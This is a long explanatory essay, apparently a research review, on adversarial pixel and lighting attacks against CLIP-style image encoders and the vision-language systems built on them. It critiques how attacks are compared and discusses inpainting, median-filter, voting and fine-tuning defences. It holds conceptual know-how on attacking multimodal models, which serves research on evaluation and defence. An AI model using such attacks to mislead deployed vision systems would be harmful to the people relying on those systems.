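XSPA is therefore comparable to a dense attack with a limit of 5/255 only in RMS change. Other measures produce very different results for the same pictures.

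| Measure | Value for XSPA | Uniform shift with the same value |
|---|---|---|
| Average absolute change | 0.0018 | 0.46/255 |
| RMS change | 0.0196 | 5/255 |
| Largest change | 0.251 | 64/255 |

The largest change is slightly above the cap of 0.25, probably because saving an image rounds 63.75 steps to 64.

The three answers differ by a factor of up to 139 because the measures weight concentrated changes differently. If an attack changes 1% of the values by 0.2 each, the average change is 0.002, the RMS change is 0.02 and the largest change is 0.2. If it changes every value by 0.02, all three are 0.02.

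None of these measures depends on where the changes are. PSNR would be the same if the attacker scattered the changes across the picture or arranged them to spell a word. A viewer probably wouldn't notice that a whole photograph was 5/255 brighter, especially without the original for comparison. Two straight lines that differ from their surroundings by 40 or 50 steps could be easy to see against a clear sky but hard to see against leaves.

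PSNR is even less suitable for comparing the X with a change in lighting. Brightening every pixel value by 0.1 gives a PSNR of 20 decibels and an RMS change five times as large as XSPA's, but the result may look like an ordinary photograph taken with a longer exposure. Ranking by PSNR would penalise lighting attacks for changes that people often accept as natural.

### Where the baseline figures come from

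Hu and colleagues' tables contain 60 results for the three lighting attacks: 12 accuracies, 12 naturalness scores, 18 caption scores and 18 answer scores. All 60 are identical to results Liu and colleagues published for the same attacks in 2025, and the scores for clean pictures match too.

The two tables even contain the same subtraction errors. Liu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues both report that ITA lowered the caption score of BLIP-2 with FlanT5-XL from 74.96 to 62.01. Both give the drop as 11.88 points, but the correct difference is 12.95. Both also give a drop of 1.63 for the natural-light attack on LLaVA-1.5, where the scores differ by 1.60.

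ITA's search and its diffusion model both involve randomness, so a new run would be very unlikely to reproduce every figure, let alone the mistakes. It would also have been slow. Hu and colleagues ran their experiments on a single graphics card. At 40 minutes per image, attacking 300 photographs on one card takes 200 hours, or about a month for all four encoders.

Reusing published results is common and can be sound if the test is the same, but the shared protocol does not establish that both teams used the same 300 photographs. Liu and colleagues list their 30 categories and took the photographs from COCO's validation set. A different choice of photographs from those categories could easily change an encoder's accuracy by a few points. That could matter for Meta-CLIP, where XSPA leads by only three points, but probably not for the largest gaps.

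Reusing old scores is a bigger problem for captions and answers. GPT-4 graded the outputs for the clean pictures and the lighting attacks for the 2025 paper, and apparently graded the XSPA outputs separately for the 2026 paper. If the later grading was stricter, because of a different version of GPT-4 or a different prompt, XSPA would look more damaging than it is. New grades for the clean pictures would have revealed such a shift, but the 2026 paper reuses the clean scores too.

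Hu and colleagues also left out Liu and colleagues' results for random relighting, which, without any search, did much of the damage that ITA did. No published test puts random colours on XSPA's X, so readers can't compare how much the search contributed to each attack.

### Were the lighting baselines strong?

The shadow and natural-light attacks, designed for small traffic-sign classifiers, are weak baselines in this test. Liu and colleagues say they kept the original set-ups and replaced only the model under attack. If that included the search limits, the natural-light attack could use only 120 queries per picture, while ITA could use up to 4,000. Keeping the original set-ups would also mean that a network trained on traffic signs predicted how light falls on objects such as elephants and beds.

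Other lighting attacks do much better. Zhao and colleagues' digital coloured triangle reduced the four encoders' accuracy to between 11% and 36% on Liu and colleagues' photographs. XSPA reduced it to between 30% and 61% in the March version of its main test. A table that included the triangle would have ranked a lighting attack first on every encoder, though by only one point on OpenCLIP. That ranking would not have been fair either, but it shows how much the result depends on which lighting attacks the table includes.

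Search settings matter just as much. XSPA leads ITA by 16 points on OpenCLIP, but XSPA's own success rate differed by 17 points between two sets of runs on that encoder. *RoBIC* (2021), a benchmark for image classifiers, describes this as a general problem, because attacks have many parameters that strongly affect their power and papers rarely state the values used.

### What the naturalness scores compare

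GPT-4o also gave XSPA higher naturalness scores than ITA, by 0.60 to 0.74 on a four-point scale. Liu and colleagues describe their prompt as an evaluation of "image illumination naturalness". The prompt also covers physical consistency and signs of an attack, but a question about lighting puts ITA at a disadvantage because ITA changes the lighting and XSPA does not. If Hu and colleagues used this prompt, it probably favoured XSPA. If they used a different one, their scores may not be on the same scale as the reused ones.

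It is also unclear how well GPT-4o's scores predict how people would rate the same images. Fazlija and colleagues had people and GPT-4o rate images from −2 (definitely modified) to 2 (definitely real). The table shows average ratings for six attacks that change colours or redraw the picture, and the share of attacked images that GPT-4o rated below 0.

| Attack | People | GPT-4o | Share that GPT-4o flagged |
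|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | −0.52 | 0.50 | 29% |
| SemAdv | −1.06 | −0.91 | 89% |
| ACA | −1.16 | −0.63 | 61% |
| DA | −1.39 | −1.51 | 89% |
| cAdv | −1.67 | −1.41 | 90% |
| NCF | −1.69 | −1.50 | 95% |

GPT-4o ranked the attacks in roughly the same order as people did, so its scores have some value. But it rated AdvPP's pictures as more likely real than modified, while people leaned the other way, and the two averages differ by a full point. AdvPP mostly sharpens edges and deforms parts of the background. The study did not test thin lines or virtual lamps, and GPT-4o could overrate the realism of one and not the other. A one-point error would be enough to reverse XSPA's lead.

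Automatic image metrics would not solve the problem. In the same study, a combination of eight such metrics ranked NCF first, although people found its pictures the least convincing. Among 15 metrics that compare an altered image with its original, even the best rarely had a correlation above 0.3 with people's judgments.

### Conditions for a fairer comparison

Hu and colleagues' comparison of the X with Top-k meets most of the conditions for a fair test. They changed only the choice of pixels, so the result supports ranking the two on that encoder. Comparing the X with lighting fairly would need more work.

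The experimenter would use one published list of photographs and count only those that the encoder classifies correctly without an attack. They would run each attack twice, once with gradients and once with scores only, to separate the effect of the permitted changes from the effect of the attacker's access to the model.

A fair comparison also requires equal effort, which can be measured in computing time or in queries. In the 40 minutes that ITA takes to attack one picture, XSPA could run about 97 times with different random seeds and keep the best result. If both attacks had only 25 seconds, ITA could render about 40 candidate pictures, enough for two rounds of its search. Matching the number of queries would give a different comparison from matching computing time, so the experimenter should report both.

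Each attack also needs a random control, with random colours on the X for the fixed-pixel attack and random lamp settings for ITA. ITA needs the neutral-light control described in the previous section as well.

Testing each attack at a single strength is not enough to rank them. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) examined 32 attacks of five types on classifiers trained to resist attacks, and concluded that only tests over a wide range of perturbation sizes can show whether robustness to one type carries over to another. An experimenter could vary the cap for XSPA and the brightness of the lamps for ITA.

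The fixed-pixel and lighting budgets have no common unit, but an experimenter could plot each attack's success against the share of people who notice the change. The curves might cross, as in this invented example.

| Share of people who notice a change | Success of the X | Success of the lamps |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 30% |
| 50% | 80% | 55% |

Here the lamps would suit an attacker who must avoid notice, while the X would suit one who doesn't have to. A test at a single strength would show only one of these results.

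Human ratings are affordable. Fazlija and colleagues recommend 50 raters per attack, each working for about 18 minutes, and estimate the cost at £215. Rating two attacks at five strengths each would therefore cost roughly £2,150. The same people should rate both attacks, mixed with untouched photographs, because their rating of an image depends on the other images they see. In the study of AdvPP, whose changes were hard to spot, people also became less sure about real photographs, rating them 0.59 on average, compared with 0.92 to 1.03 in the four studies with more obvious changes.

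### What a fair comparison could not settle

Plotting success against visibility treats two attacks as equal if people notice them equally often. Other scales may produce a different order. In *MultiRobustBench*, Dai, Mahloujifar and colleagues (2023) suggest measuring an attack's strength by the error rate of the best model against it. They also score each model by its accuracy as a percentage of the best model's accuracy under the same attack.

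Suppose the best available model kept 60% accuracy under XSPA and 50% under ITA. As percentages of those figures, OpenCLIP's accuracies of 30% and 46% would become scores of 50 and 92, so it would be far from the best available result under XSPA but close to it under ITA. This scale helps to distinguish a weak model from a difficult attack. However, someone would first have to train CLIP-style encoders to resist each attack, and the scores would change whenever a better defence appeared.

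Even a fair comparison would not show which robust accuracy is lower, because any attack gives only an upper bound on robust accuracy. OpenCLIP classified at most 13% of the photographs correctly in XSPA's best run and 46% under ITA, but a better search for lamp positions might bring the ITA figure below the XSPA one. Ruling that out would require a mathematical proof that enough photographs withstand every permitted lamp setting. Such a proof would be very difficult because ITA uses a diffusion model that redraws the whole picture.

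The comparison also could not show which attack is more dangerous to a particular system, because that depends on who can edit its image files, who can light the scenes in front of its cameras, and whether anyone checks the pictures.

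## What may be claimed about robustness after a test against one restricted attacker?

A test against one restricted attacker can prove that a model is vulnerable to that attacker and to every attacker with at least the same freedom. A failed attack doesn't prove that the model is robust against attackers with more freedom. Without a mathematical guarantee, it doesn't prove robustness against the tested attacker either.

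### What a successful attack proves

In the Top-k test, XSPA's average untargeted success rate was 86.78%, so OpenCLIP's robust accuracy against the X is at most 13.22%. Top-k's rate was 94.78%, so robust accuracy is at most 5.22% against an attacker who may change any 1,532 pixels by up to 0.25. This second limit does not apply to the X, because Top-k could change pixels that the X does not cover.

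These limits also hold for attackers who can change more pixels or make larger changes, but not for an attacker with 500 pixels or one whose changes are capped at 0.1.

Combining runs can tighten the limits. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends scoring each image by the most successful attack on it. The three Top-k runs left 15, 16 and 16 photographs correctly classified. Hu and colleagues give only the total for each run, so the combined limit could be anywhere from zero, if no photograph survived all three, to 5%, if the same 15 survived every run.

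An attacker's knowledge affects the chance of finding a misleading change, but not whether one exists. The 13.22% limit would therefore hold even if OpenCLIP's weights were secret. An attacker who can make only a few queries would probably do less damage, so any claim about practical risk has to specify the attacker's access.

XSPA's success refutes a developer's robustness claim only if the claim covers the kind of changes XSPA makes. It would not refute a claim that a model withstands changes of up to 4/255, because XSPA changes some values by 64/255. Carlini and colleagues consider attacks outside a defence's stated threat model useful because they can show that the defence has limited practical value, but they do not count such attacks as breaking the defence.

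### What a failed attack proves

Suppose XSPA misled a new encoder on only 10% of the photographs. There may be few colourings of the X that would mislead it, or the search may have missed ones that would. We can't tell which from the failed attacks alone.

The search certainly missed many successful attacks in XSPA's main test on OpenCLIP, and Gilmer and colleagues describe a warning sign that would have revealed this. The sign is "hardness inversion", in which a model seems more robust to a more powerful attacker. One of their examples is a model that seems more robust to untargeted attacks than to targeted ones, although untargeted attacks are easier. XSPA's untargeted success rate was 70% in the main test, but its targeted success rate was 83% in the Top-k test's shorter runs.

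A gradient-based attack can also fail because the model's gradients are not useful for the search. If a defence rounds every colour to one of a few levels, a tiny change usually has no effect on the output, so the gradient is zero. XSPA would then have no direction to follow, even if larger changes would fool the model. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it can also arise unintentionally during training. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a handwritten-digit classifier against three kinds of gradient attack. It appeared to resist all three, but its accuracy was only 52% under attacks that did not use gradients.

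A defence can fail even after its developers have tested it with adaptive attacks, which are attacks designed around that particular defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) broke thirteen published defences whose developers had tested them this way. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen.

Carlini and colleagues recommend several checks before anyone treats a failed attack as evidence of robustness:

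- Doubling the number of steps should not increase the success rate.
- The search should start from random points. XSPA always starts with no change, so its three seeds vary less than three random starts would. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) raises a similar concern about Tramèr and Boneh's results, which more random starts might have lowered.
- Attacks without gradients should succeed less often than attacks with them. If they succeed more often, the model is probably masking its gradients.
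- Success should rise with the size of the permitted change and eventually reach 100%.

The last check needs adjusting for the X. Even with no limit on the colours, the other 99% of the picture still shows the object, so the attack might fail on some photographs whatever colours the lines are. The tester should also add pixels until the attack succeeds on every photograph.

### Defending against a known X

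Gilmer and colleagues note that a defender has a large advantage if the attacker has to commit to a method first. XSPA's attacker commits to the location of the changes, so the defender can use a simple form of inpainting, replacing those pixels with colours from their neighbours.

Suppose a pixel on the X has a red value of 0.40, and the nearest pixels off the X have values of 0.50 and 0.60. The attacker can change 0.40 to anything from 0.15 to 0.65, but the defender replaces it with 0.55 in every case. If g is the filling step and M is the mask,

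g(x + M ⊙ δ) = g(x) for every δ

The encoder therefore receives the same picture whether or not it was attacked. Its robust accuracy against the X equals its accuracy on clean pictures after filling, so the defender can measure it without running an attack. The defender must fill the pixels before any resizing, which would blend the altered pixels with their neighbours.

Filling probably does little harm, because the defender loses only about 1% of the pixels, in thin lines. The loss could matter if a line crosses something small, such as a distant traffic light. Hu and colleagues did not test filling or any other defence, so the actual effect is unknown.

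Suppose OpenCLIP still classified 288 of the 300 photographs correctly after filling. Its robust accuracy against this X would be 96%, up from at most 13%. But an attacker could move the X ten pixels to one side, so that almost all of its pixels missed the filled area. Moving the centre made little difference to XSPA's success on the undefended encoder, so the attack would probably work about as well as before. Discarding the second X's pixels too would remove another 1% of the picture, and the attacker could move the lines again.

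A defender can apply a median filter without knowing where the lines are. The filter replaces each colour value with the middle one of the values around it. A diagonal line two pixels thick covers about 9 of the 25 pixels in a 5-by-5 window, so the middle value always lies within the range of the unaltered colours, though the attacker can still shift it within that range. Near the crossing, the lines cover more than half the window and the attacker has more control. An attacker who knew about the filter could also put the pixels in one block, such as a 39-by-39 square (1,521 pixels), and a small median filter would leave most of it intact.

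The X is therefore a useful diagnostic test but a poor target for a defence, because a developer who optimises for it can score very well without making the model much safer. Real attackers may also have easier options. Gilmer and colleagues point out that someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over, which is easier than designing a subtle perturbation.

### A guarantee when the location is unknown

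A defender who doesn't know where the changes will be can sometimes guarantee robustness by classifying separate parts of the image and taking a vote. One such defence protects against a single square patch.

A defender cuts a vertical band 19 pixels wide from a picture 384 pixels wide. A classifier sees only this band and votes for a label. The defender repeats this for all 384 starting columns, wrapping bands that pass the right edge around to the left, and outputs the label with the most votes.

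A patch 39 pixels wide can touch at most 39 + 19 − 1 = 57 bands, wherever it is. The other 327 bands contain no part of the patch, so their votes can't change. Each vote that moves from the leading label to its rival shrinks the lead by two, so the lead can shrink by at most 114. If the lead is larger than that, no patch of this size can change the label.

For example, suppose a dog picture gets 260 votes for "dog" and 90 for "cat". The picture is safe with this lead of 170, because "dog" would still win by 203 votes to 147 in the worst case. With 230 votes against 120, the lead would be only 110 and there would be no guarantee, although an attack might still fail.

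This is a certificate, because it covers every position and colouring of the patch and holds whatever the attacker knows. If the classifier labels 60 of 100 pictures correctly with a large enough lead, its robust accuracy against such patches is at least 60% on those 100 pictures. However, the classifier has to recognise objects from bands that cover only 5% of the picture, which will probably reduce its accuracy on clean images.

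The guarantee does not cover the X. If the lines run from one side of the picture to the other, they cross every band and could change every vote. Even an X 200 pixels wide would touch 218 bands, more than half, so no lead would be large enough for the guarantee to hold.

Voting can in principle protect against scattered pixel changes too, if the classifier sees random samples of pixels instead of bands. But this works only if fewer than half of the samples contain an altered pixel. When 1.04% of the pixels may change, more than half will contain one if each sample has more than 66 pixels. The classifier would have to recognise the object from at most 66 of the image's 147,456 pixels, so this method is unlikely to give a useful guarantee against an attacker who can choose any 1,532 pixels.

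Carlini and colleagues prefer proofs to attacks where proofs are possible, but note that most proofs cover only the images tested. The defender can recount the votes for each new image, but a large lead shows only that the label is stable, not that it is correct.

### Does protection carry over to other attacks?

Tramèr and Boneh proved that a classifier can sometimes resist one kind of change to its input only by being vulnerable to another. In their example, a classifier tells two classes apart using one strong feature and many weak ones. The strong feature is usually +1 for the first class and −1 for the second. Each weak feature is mostly noise, but its average is slightly above zero for the first class and slightly below zero for the second.

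Suppose the strong feature is right 95% of the time, and each of 10,000 weak features has an average of ±0.02 and a standard deviation of 1. The table shows the accuracy of two simple classifiers, calculated from these invented numbers. The dense attack can change every feature by up to 0.04. The sparse attack can change the features by at most 2 in total, and can apply all of that change to one feature.

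| The classifier uses | No attack | Dense attack | Sparse attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0% |
| The sum of the weak features | 98% | 2% | 98% |

The dense attack is too weak to reverse the strong feature, but it shifts the sum of the weak features by 400, twice the sum's average size. The sparse attack can reverse the strong feature but barely affects the sum. Tramèr and Boneh proved that any classifier's average error over the two attacks on this task must be at least 50%, so no classifier can do better than one that always answers with the same class.

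Real images are more complicated, so the conflict may be milder. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on small images, a model trained against several attacks was usually 5 to 10 points less accurate under attack than separate models trained against each one.

Separate tests can also overstate a model's robustness to an attacker who can choose between methods. Suppose an encoder classifies 80% of photographs correctly under an attack on the X and 70% under a lighting attack. If the attacker can use whichever works on each photograph, the encoder classifies between 50% and 70% correctly, depending on how much the failures overlap. A better search might find more failures, so only the 70% upper bound is certain to hold. An attacker who mixes two kinds of change can do better still. Tramèr and Boneh proved that combining slight noise with a small rotation can be stronger than either alone, even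 when the attacker has to split the budget between them.

Gilmer and colleagues tested an attack similar to the X on a classifier of handwritten digits, which Madry and colleagues had trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel. This was the best defence of its kind at the time. Gilmer and colleagues drew a line at a random angle across each digit and tried again until the classifier made a mistake. Half the time, they needed six queries or fewer. The lines were plainly visible and the images were tiny, so the result may not carry over to CLIP, but it shows that strong protection against dense changes can fail against simple lines.

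### Testing against unforeseen attacks

Developers can't train a model against every possible attack, so some researchers test models on attacks left out of training. Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, trained 48 classifiers on 100 ImageNet categories, with each classifier trained against one kind of attack at one strength. They measured robustness to other attacks, such as artificial fog, snow and warping. A score of 100 means a classifier does as well against an attack as the best classifiers trained against it. The table shows the results for some of the classifiers trained on dense attacks, with the training limit on a 0–255 scale.

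| Training limit | Clean accuracy | Score against dense attacks | Average score against six unforeseen attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attacks in training | 86.7% | 7.3 | 14.0 |
| 4 | 83.9% | 72.1 | 42.3 |
| 16 | 74.5% | 89.1 | 37.5 |
| 32 | 70.8% | 88.1 | 31.8 |

Moderate training made the classifier more robust to both the familiar attack and the unforeseen ones. Raising the limit from 4 to 16 made it more robust to dense attacks but less robust to the others. A developer who measured only dense attacks would therefore have chosen the wrong model for defending against an unpredictable attacker.

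An expanded version of the same paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), includes 19 attacks, eight of which form the main benchmark. Of those eight, Kaleidoscope is the closest to coloured lines or triangles. It places coloured polygons over the image and adjusts their colours and edges. The table shows ImageNet accuracy in per cent.

| Classifier | Clean | Dense attack, 4/255 | Average of eight attacks | Kaleidoscope |
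|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary training | 76.1 | 0.0 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| ResNet-50, trained on dense attacks | 54.5 | 38.9 | 10.0 | 0.7 |
| ConvNeXt-base, trained on dense attacks | 76.1 | 58.0 | 22.3 | 2.5 |
| ConvNeXt-V2-large, ordinary training | 87.3 | 0.0 | 19.2 | 16.1 |

Training on dense attacks improved ResNet-50's average on the eight attacks by about eight points but hardly helped against Kaleidoscope, which uses coloured shapes. An ordinary ConvNeXt-V2-large failed completely against dense attacks, yet it withstood Kaleidoscope much better than a ConvNeXt-base trained on dense attacks. A dense test can therefore rank two models in the opposite order from a test with coloured shapes. The comparison does not show that dense training made ConvNeXt-base more vulnerable, because ConvNeXt-V2-large is a larger network and had more training data.

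### CLIP encoders trained to resist attacks

Developers can make a CLIP-style encoder more robust through adversarial fine-tuning, which means training it further on attacked images. For each training image, an attack searches for a harmful change within the limit, and the training step then adjusts the encoder to reduce the harm. The best-known result is Robust CLIP, made with a method called FARE. FARE trains the encoder to give attacked images nearly the same vectors that the original CLIP gives the clean ones, so unlike two other methods, TeCoA and PMG-AFT, it needs no labels.

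*Diversifying Counterattacks* (2025) compares the three methods after fine-tuning on a small version of ImageNet with a limit of 4/255. The table shows its results on the ten-category STL10 set. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the share of incoming images that would have to be attacked before the fine-tuned encoder made fewer mistakes overall than the original.

| Encoder | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack, 4/255 | Break-even share of attacked images |
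|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 96.41% | 0.04% | — |
| FARE | 89.11% | 17.72% | 29% |
| TeCoA | 81.69% | 31.91% | 32% |
| PMG-AFT | 84.35% | 35.77% | 25% |

The last column gives the break-even share, c / (c + g), where c is the number of points fine-tuning loses on clean images and g is the number it gains on attacked ones. For FARE, this is 7.30 / (7.30 + 17.68), or 29%. The formula assumes all errors are equally harmful, so a defence may be worthwhile at a much lower share if errors under attack do more harm.

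Robust encoders also lower accuracy on unaltered images in systems that write text. In *Robust-LLaVA*, Malik, Shamshad and colleagues (2025) found that replacing LLaVA's encoder with FARE's lowered its score on VQAv2, a set of questions about pictures, from 75.66% to 66.56%. The replacement raised the score under a dense attack at 4/255 from 0.52% to 28.94%. Gilmer and colleagues describe a "test set attack", in which the attacker changes nothing and hopes for a mistake. FARE raises the success rate of that attack on VQAv2 from about 24% to 33%.

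Malik and colleagues got better results under attack with a larger encoder that was adversarially trained on far more data. They also trained LLaVA to work with the new encoder instead of just swapping it in. The table shows CIDEr scores for captions of COCO photographs.

| Encoder in LLaVA | Clean | Dense attack, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 126.49 | 3.57 |
| FARE | 117.26 | 35.14 |
| Large robust encoder | 110.40 | 76.59 |

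None of these figures comes from a test with sparse changes, patches or lighting, and Hu and colleagues attacked only undefended encoders. There is some reason to expect fine-tuned encoders to resist the X better. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* reports that fine-tuning reduces an encoder's sensitivity to small pixel changes by orders of magnitude. By the linear estimate, an attack on every pixel at 4/255 has about six times the effect of the X, so an encoder that withstands that attack on a photograph should usually withstand the X too.

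But the linear estimate is least reliable for changes as large as 64/255, and fine-tuning at 4/255 never exposes the encoder to changes like these. The lines on handwritten digits and the Kaleidoscope results are also reasons for doubt. Running XSPA and Top-k on the original CLIP and its fine-tuned versions would settle the question for those encoders, and would take only 12 seconds per photograph.

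The evidence on natural changes is mixed. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tested classification, segmentation and question answering on difficult natural images, and Robust CLIP did worse than ordinary CLIP in most cases, possibly because making an encoder less sensitive to pixels also loses useful detail. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* supports this explanation, finding that fine-tuning makes the encoder less expressive, and advises against relying on it alone. However, Malik and colleagues report that their large robust encoders made LLaVA more resilient to common image corruptions. The amount and variety of training may therefore matter as much as whether encoders are trained on attacks.

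Some newer defences leave the encoder unchanged and instead add a "counterattack", which alters each incoming image. *Diversifying Counterattacks* scored 69.16% on STL10 under attack, with almost no loss on clean images. Such a score is evidence of robustness only if the attacker planned for the counterattack. Carlini and colleagues recommend giving the attacker access to the complete defence, including any step that runs when an image arrives.

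### Wording a robustness claim

"Robust to sparse attacks" is too vague to check because it omits how many pixels the attacker may change and by how much. Testing on more datasets doesn't solve this. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025), for example, evaluates its fine-tuned encoder on 16 datasets, so its results apply to a wider range of subjects. But its main attack is a dense one at 4/255, so the results do not establish robustness to other kinds of change.

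A good claim also states what the test left out. *Robustness in Both Domains* (2025) fine-tunes CLIP's text encoder against attacks on text and combines it with a robust image encoder. The paper states that the tests did not include attacks on the image and text together, which could still succeed.

The following claim about an imaginary encoder contains the necessary details. The figures are invented.

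> Choosing from 80 labels, encoder E correctly classified 285 of 300 listed COCO photographs without an attack, and 240 after the most successful attack on each photograph. The attacker knew the weights and every step of the defence, and could change any 1,532 pixels in each 384 by 384 image by up to 0.25 per colour value. On each photograph, the attacker ran a gradient attack with ten random starts of 1,000 steps, then an attack without gradients that used 50,000 queries. Doubling the number of steps did not change the result. Robust accuracy on these photographs is therefore at most 80%, and a stronger attack might lower that figure. The test did not cover other encoders, captioning, question answering or changes in lighting.
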